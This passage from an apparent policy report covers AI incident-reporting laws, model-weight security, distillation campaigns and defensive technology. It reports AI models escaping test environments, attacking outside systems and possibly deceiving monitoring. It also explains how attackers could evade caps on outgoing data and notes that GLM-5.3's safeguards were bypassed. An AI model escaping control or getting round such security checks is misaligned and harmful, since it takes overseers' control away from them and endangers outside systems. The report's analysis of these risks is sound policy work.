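| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework; model report, including intended behaviour; serious incidents | EU AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
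| FRONTIER Act, reporting (proposed) | Safety framework; model reports; incidents; risk from internal use | Public; Commerce Department for incidents and internal use | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal risk every three months | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, audits (proposed) | Compliance with the framework; adequacy of safeguards | Auditor; Commerce Department; edited version for the public | Compliance yearly; adequacy at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

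California's $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer it covers. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but counts each day as a separate violation, so a report that was a month late could cost about $30 million. An EU fine could reach €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The federal bill isn't stricter in every way. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's rule covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in its model reports. The bill also allows the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not to lower them. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), includes the same limit. If better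 methods allowed developers to train a dangerous model with less computing power, the department would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. SB 1047 had a similar problem with its $100 million threshold.

A wealthy company that sells very little could also escape some of the requirements in both laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a developer worth $32 billion at last report, whose website had about 320 words. A company like this could spend billions on a powerful model for its own use, but either law would count it as a large developer only if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded a threshold. Below that threshold, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but not publish a framework or report regularly on internal use.

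### The July 2026 incident

IFP noted that neither California's law nor New York's required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked outside systems. This is because SB 53, the California law, counts loss of control or theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An attack on computer systems would not normally meet any of these conditions. The definition also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether breaking through a technical barrier counts as deception. OpenAI's next quarterly summary to California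 might have mentioned the incident, but only if the company had included it in an assessment of internal risk, and the public would not have seen the summary.

Illinois's law would probably have led to the same result, because its definitions are so similar. The Illinois audit might later have shown whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The EU Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models, a description that fits the July attack well. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the duty applied to an unreleased one.

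The FRONTIER Act would have made the clearest difference. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the bill's four definitions of a critical incident don't require harm. Loss of control is enough, and so is unauthorised access to the weights. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that models which took over one of its computing clusters were still under control. The company would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then have ordered a special assessment of it. The public would still have had no right to a prompt account, because the bill provides only for a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, starting by January 2028.

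A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

IFP reports that Anthropic and Britain's AISI have described incidents similar to July's, but less elaborate, since it happened. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Regulators could learn from these cases before anyone dies. If a law requires companies to report incidents only after someone is injured, each company can decide whether to tell anyone else about cases like these.

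### SB 53's first year

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the supporting evidence so that public bodies can check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the approach for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify*, about a year after the law passed. They regard it as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

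They judge SB 53 favourably, with reservations. The law quickly influenced New York and Illinois, but they think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. It also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. Several contributors are close to the subject, which gives them useful knowledge but is also a reason to want a more independent review. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

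The public has little evidence so far about how well the confidential channels work. The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due on 1 January 2027, and both will leave out names. If the summary of incident reports contains few incidents, it will be hard to tell whether little went wrong or the definition of an incident excluded most of what did.

The best-known measure of openness across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The questions had changed since 2024, so some of the drop may be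 due to the new questions rather than greater secrecy.

These scores predate SB 53's first year in force, so they are a baseline for judging the law but not evidence of its effect. The index also covers much more than safety. A company can gain points by describing its training data, but readers learn little from that about whether the model could escape from a test. IBM's high score shows that a large company can be very open, though IBM doesn't face quite the same pressures as developers competing to build the most capable models.

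### Whether disclosure becomes paperwork

Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires would not help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous. A developer below the $500 million threshold can satisfy the publication rule for a new model by stating the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the company.

The larger companies' duties can also look like what they were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that modest proposals close to industry practice had become law while the strictest ones had failed. But once a practice becomes a legal duty, a company can no longer quietly stop publishing when it has bad news, and a careless competitor has to meet the same minimum. AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, considers compulsory transparency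 the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Businesses also worry about having to comply with many governments' rules. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that differing state rules are costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace them. For now the burden looks manageable, since only three states have such laws and the laws are similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. For example, a company that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline.

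The objection will become stronger if states start to diverge. The FRONTIER Act would prevent that by creating a single national standard, an aim emphasised in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But a single standard would also end the experiments that led Illinois to add an audit. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports industry complaints about "aggressive" auditing and data-sharing duties in a draft of the bill.

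Disclosure is worth the trouble only if someone acts on it, and events in California provide some evidence that people do. In September 2026, after alarm over AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his administration recommended that the state set its own safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting. It also asked for the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Information about incidents clearly influenced policy, but much of it was about escapes from test environments, which SB 53 generally doesn't require companies to report.

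Lawmakers should therefore answer the paperwork objection by requiring fewer trivial facts and more useful ones. Dropping California's requirement to list supported languages would not reduce safety. The state would gain a lot from having developers promptly report escapes and stolen weights, even when nobody gets hurt.

### Trade secrets

Developers can legitimately want to keep some information from competitors, and a few details could help attackers. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

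This may protect secrets too well. SB 53 doesn't automatically give any official the complete version, so a company could withhold an embarrassing test result by vaguely citing trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap. When a developer removed something from its framework or a model report, the Commerce Department would get the full text. If officials thought a developer had removed too much from a verifier's report, they could ask for a review, and the department would have 30 days to decide.

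IFP wants general technical facts about the industry published, such as how performance improves with scale. It thinks the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of them. If so, publication would mainly help academics and legislators catch up. The companies seem likely to know the broad trends, though outsiders can't verify what each one knows. IFP would make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

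The argument is weaker for facts about a single company. A breakdown of how Anthropic divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers would tell OpenAI something about Anthropic's plans. IFP accepts this and argues that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm. But the government could get most of the benefit from a confidential report, and researchers could work with figures combined across several companies. Incident reports are much less of a problem, because OpenAI could tell officials that a model had escaped, what it had attacked and for how long without revealing how it had trained the model.

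## Information security: keeping models from being stolen

The most valuable thing a thief can steal from an AI developer is usually the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because all the computing power, data and research behind a model go into them. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

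### What else a thief could take

A thief might also want the methods that developers use to train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing them. A valuable method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, whereas weights fill terabytes. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only the parts of a secret they need for their work. Protecting a method from the most capable states could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. These measures would probably slow researchers down, because they make progress partly by talking to one another. Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips and data to train a model, but the methods can help the thief build later models too.

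Other people abuse their access to a model without taking anything from the developer's computers, for example by opening accounts under false names and using its answers to train their own model.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others include bribing employees, getting a spy hired and breaking in with weapons. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

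### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale grades a system by the strongest attacker it can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of the measures needed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers; encryption whenever they move; outside security reviews |
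| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of weights while the model runs; four independent layers |
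| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, but the gaps between levels vary widely. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful of operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

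A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security won't help if a spy gets a job with access to the weights, or if someone leaves an extra copy on a poorly guarded server.

The scale rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts, and it is more reliable at its lower levels than at its higher ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. A developer that has carried out the SL5 measures would therefore have a plausible but unproven defence against the most capable states.

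### Where developers stand

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a July 2025 proposal for new AI institutions, states that no company was meeting even SL3.

Anthropic's own account is more favourable. When it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs.

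Both accounts could be right. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, whereas Anthropic's standard excludes the most sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets its own standard.

Some outsiders doubt even that. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also run data centres for AI developers, and a spy with physical access to the machines is much harder to stop than one who must break in over the internet. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because publishing every detail of a developer's defences would help attackers, but an auditor with confidential access could do more.

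Smaller developers may not have enough staff to meet strict security requirements. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports that RAND's security levels have strongly influenced company safety policies, but that some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. Such a company would probably benefit more from cheap, ready-made protection than from a stricter policy.

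### A cap on outgoing data

One safeguard relies on the weights being too large to copy out quickly over a slow connection. The developer keeps them on a restricted group of machines, finds every connection through which data can leave, and limits the transfer speed. If the outgoing traffic looks unusual, security staff or automatic systems block it and look for an intruder.

The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed at which they leave:

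t = S / r

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. An attacker copying them at 100 megabytes a second would need less than six hours, so a theft that began at midnight could be finished before most staff arrived at work. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days, giving defenders much more time to notice it.

Customers who use a model for text need little data. If 5,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the answers total one megabyte a second. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off the customers and quickly attract attention, but hiding the weights in a tenth of the traffic would take about 230 days. Images and video require far more data, so a company that sells them would find it harder to operate under a low cap on outgoing data.

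The cap has to apply to the total from all exits. A popular model runs in many places at once, and an attacker who controlled 100 exits, each limited to one megabyte a second, could send a different piece of the weights through each and again finish in under six hours. The attacker could also compress the weights. Storing each number in four bits instead of 16 would shrink them to a quarter of their size and cut the copying time from 23 days to less than six, though the copy might perform somewhat worse.

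An attacker who has taken over the computers may also be able to turn off a cap on outgoing data that is enforced only in software, so RAND calls for hardware limits at SL4. Those limits won't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, and they do almost nothing to protect a training method short enough to email.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this safeguard. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it would seriously disrupt legitimate use without stopping thieves. The disruption could be greatest during training, when computers in different places may need to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard would require any data above the limit to travel on encrypted physical drives, which they acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

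In May 2025, Anthropic called its cap on outbound data preliminary. It expected eventually to set limits low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of the system would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. To install the cap, the company also had to learn how data was leaving its network, which helped it detect other attacks. Karnofsky considers the cap a "pretty good bet", though not an obviously correct use of the effort. The arithmetic supports that view if the developer counts the data leaving by every route and responds quickly to alarms.

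### Why theft would matter so much

Theft of a model is irreversible because the developer can't recover every copy of the file. RAND points to leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and considers at least one of them to have been among the leading models at the time. Neither leak is known to have caused a catastrophe, but those models were much weaker than today's.

A thief can also ignore the developer's safeguards. Painter compares a model's refusals to protection at the front door, while stolen weights give an attacker a way in at the back. So a company's promise to block dangerous requests means little unless it also promises to secure the weights.

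The evidence that strong attackers are trying to steal the weights is less direct. States certainly have the means. RAND cites remarks by a former FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates that North Korea spends around $400–800 million a year on cyber operations. These figures don't show how many hackers target AI models. But states steal other valuable technology, and most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is trying.

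Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strategic case for protecting models in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if China stole a model that could automate AI research, it could use the model to make very rapid progress of its own. The United States would lose its lead, and with it the chance to slow down and make its systems safer. Aschenbrenner thought training methods needed protection even more urgently than weights, because developers were already working out the methods that later systems would depend on.

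The safety argument holds only if the leading country would use its lead to slow down, and it might instead use the extra time to move further ahead. Even so, theft would make a voluntary slowdown harder, since a company can't safely pause for six months if a rival can steal its work and continue. People who favour a slower pace therefore have a reason to support strong security even if they don't share Aschenbrenner's view of China.

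### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. The best-documented cases of copying involve distillation, which is training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill another company's model by sending it huge numbers of requests and saving the answers.

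In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions.

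The US government made similar accusations in a White House memo in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies believe political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had copied from 18 American models.

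China's commerce ministry rejected the charges the next day, arguing that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but object to the false accounts, the evasion of blocks and the scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the evidence it describes is fairly specific. For example, it linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched data from other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

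In the other prominent cases, AI models themselves gained unauthorised access. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack. OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's models also got into other companies' systems during internal testing. Cases like these give developers a reason to guard against attacks from inside their networks even when they trust every employee.

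### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

Protecting a model's weights may seem pointless if a competitor can copy its abilities by asking it questions. Attackers who copy models this way have also been hard to shut out. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the suspicious requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

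Developers can look for signs of distillation across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of near-identical requests. They can also verify customers' identities more strictly and warn one another about suspicious networks. The US agencies also recommend changing a model's responses when a developer suspects distillation. But eSecurity Planet notes that large businesses can produce some of the same warning signs, so a crude defence would harm legitimate customers.

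However, distillation gives a competitor less than theft would. The competitor learns only from the answers the model gives, and needs its own chips and a reasonably good model to train. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement of the effect. The company also uses this argument to support export controls on chips, which it already favoured.

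More importantly, outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A thief inside Anthropic's network could have taken that model before its release. Weight security is therefore most valuable for unreleased models and for abilities the developer withholds from the public, such as advanced hacking. It does much less to protect skills that any customer can observe.

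### Whether weight security deserves priority

Karnofsky used to emphasise securing model weights and accepts some responsibility for the attention it received. He still considers it extremely important but is no longer sure it should be the top security priority, partly because he has a better sense of how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers. At Anthropic, the focus on weights may also have drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks.

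RAND's interviews partly support him. The experts disagreed about many advanced measures but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic systems matter, since these let a security team see what is happening and respond. A company that installs a sophisticated cap on outgoing data but doesn't know which of its computers need updating has its priorities wrong. But the basics also protect weights, so the two goals conflict less than they first appear to.

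Karnofsky's more serious doubt is about timing. He thinks Anthropic would need something like a pause to protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years. Painter also notes a debate about how long a company could hold out against a determined state. If Karnofsky is right, a developer that keeps racing will probably have models that a leading state can steal.

That would be a strong objection to relying on security alone, but there would still be good reasons to improve it. Terrorists and criminal groups are much weaker than leading states, and SL3 could keep a dangerous model away from most of them. Better security also makes theft more expensive for a state. An operation that takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars ties up people the state could have used elsewhere, and the state may have to target one developer instead of five. Even a delay helps if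 the developer or the government uses it to prepare. But for models so dangerous that no state should be able to steal them, Karnofsky's point implies that developers should be ready to stop until the protection exists.

Another objection to spending heavily on security is that open-weight developers may soon match whatever a thief could steal. If they trail the leading companies by only a few months, expensive protection for an ordinary commercial model delays access to its abilities only by that long. But a new hacking ability could be most dangerous in those months, when few people have repaired their software. The objection is also weaker for models that a company keeps to itself, since these may be well ahead of any model available to download. A sensible developer would therefore spend most on protecting its newest and most dangerous models and relax the protection once similar abilities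 are freely available.

### Work on SL5 and government standards

The most ambitious effort to protect models from theft by states is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project begun in March 2025 that involves security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its approach resembles Winter and Bullock's radical optionality. Companies would start now on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design, and could postpone the more disruptive measures.

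The task force's first draft standard, published in March 2026, would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated areas of that network, called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and approved code could run. Nobody would enter the most sensitive rooms alone, and data would stay encrypted until it was inside the AI chip.

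A model on this network couldn't serve the public. The task force has in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If so, isolation would be much more affordable for that company than for one that depends on customers' payments to finance its next model.

Several parts of the plan don't work yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. They aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled enemy has tampered with. The draft also leaves out measures specifically for AI systems that try to escape, although many of the defences against spies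 should also help against such systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current course, developers will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reach SL5.

Government standards are less demanding. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expected to publish cybersecurity guidance for AI that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST was also working with CAISI on sets of security measures for different kinds of AI system. Such guidance can give companies a clear target, but it doesn't require them to meet it.

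In *AI Security Priorities*, the contributing experts ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important task. Under such a strategy, the government would make clear how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged critical AI systems. Deterrence makes sense if companies can't keep the most capable states out, but it works only if the government can identify the attacker and is willing to act. The experts also gave high rankings to tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and to confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so their enthusiasm for outside security testing deserves some caution.

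Sharing information about attacks ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Companies already share some of this information. For example, Anthropic confirmed some of its findings about distillation with industry partners who had seen the same attackers on their own systems.

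## Defensive technology and the time before an ability spreads

Even perfect security at the leading companies wouldn't stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because open-weight developers have recently caught up within months. Defensive technology can make that spread less dangerous if people build and install it in time.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper on existential risks that people who can't prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to influence which technologies arrive before it. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this "differential technological development". For example, the world would ideally have working defences against nanotechnology weapons before many countries had such weapons.

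*Differential Technology Development*, by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), describes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risks of another. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as when a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests about weapons. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects without changing it, as a vaccine protects against an engineered virus. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal plants. A government that follows this approach has to decide only which of two technologies should come first, not whether either is good overall, but it still has to predict how people will use them.

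Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, puts most of the effort into speeding up protective technology and favours defences that people can use without a central authority deciding who deserves them. Clean indoor air and a worldwide surveillance system might both stop an epidemic, but clean air fits d/acc much better because whoever runs the surveillance could turn it against the people it protects.

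Buterin later conceded that faster defence might not be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He suggested this only for cases where milder measures seemed too weak.

### A tool that both sides can use

A respirator is clearly defensive, since it is useless as a weapon. An AI system that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because a company can use it to repair its products and a criminal can use it to break into them.

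A simple model shows when such a tool helps defenders. Suppose a program has N serious flaws. Attackers and defenders search separately with equally good tools, and each side has a probability p of finding any particular flaw. If defenders fix everything they find, the average number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have missed is:

N × p × (1 − p)

Better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search it independently with equally good tools, and defenders fix what they find. If the tools find 10% of the flaws, attackers have about nine to use. If they find half, attackers have 25. If they find 95%, attackers have only about five, because defenders have found nearly everything too. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019),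 which examined how the advantage between attackers and defenders shifts as both invest more.

The model overstates how well defenders do in one respect, because it assumes they repair every flaw they find. If they repair only half, the 95% tool leaves attackers with about 50 flaws instead of five. But it also underestimates the benefit of getting a tool first. Two people using the same AI model will often find the same flaws, so a defender who gets the AI model first can remove many of the flaws an attacker would have found. Whether a flaw-finding tool counts as defensive technology therefore depends on whether defenders get it first and how quickly they can repair what it finds.

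### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of CSET gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the period when defenders know what is coming but most attackers can't yet do it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train the first model that can do something dangerous, and better methods cut that cost by two-thirds every year. After four years, the same ability would cost about $1.2 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Toner observes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

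Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which making a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time, so Toner doubts nonproliferation as a lasting strategy, though she supports restrictions that delay an ability's spread for a limited time.

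The argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time. Export controls on chips can help with a frontier target, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. A model can be good enough for that without being the best, and more people can get such a model every year.

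A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or by using better forecasts and tests to recognise the danger sooner. It can then use the time to train the staff of power companies, put new AI defences into common software, or stockpile protective equipment. Much of this work doesn't require AI. Toner, who says she is no expert in hacking or biology, offers these measures only as a sketch.

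She also says that the argument does not cover loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Defenders can prepare for misuse with a stronger model than the attacker has, but nobody has a stronger model if the newest one is itself the attacker. The danger may then begin inside the developer's own computers, before anyone outside has heard of it.

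Even for misuse, Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, particularly if several dangers arrived at once. New techniques could also make models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no warning period.

### How long the buffer lasts now

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the time before an ability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. By this measure, several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

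Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index of general ability. Separate estimates for hacking appear in Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days by 3 December |
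| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But its size depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, an attack AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

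Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that they lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. For hacking, it is reasonable to plan on a lag of about half a year, though a cautious defender would assume less. Applying that figure to biology would require separate tests.

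All these estimates count from when a closed model becomes public. Defenders have more time if developers warn them about unreleased models, and less if someone steals the weights. An attacker also needs computers to run a large open-weight model, but that is a weak obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Renting access is also cheap. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

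### Slowing the release of hacking ability

Two Chinese developers tried to limit the danger of their open-weight models in 2026. One of them, Z.ai, had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

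Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, and the safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, but weak safeguards are to be expected when anyone can download and modify a model.

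Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising with further training, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later trial-and-error training. It removed both for the released version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

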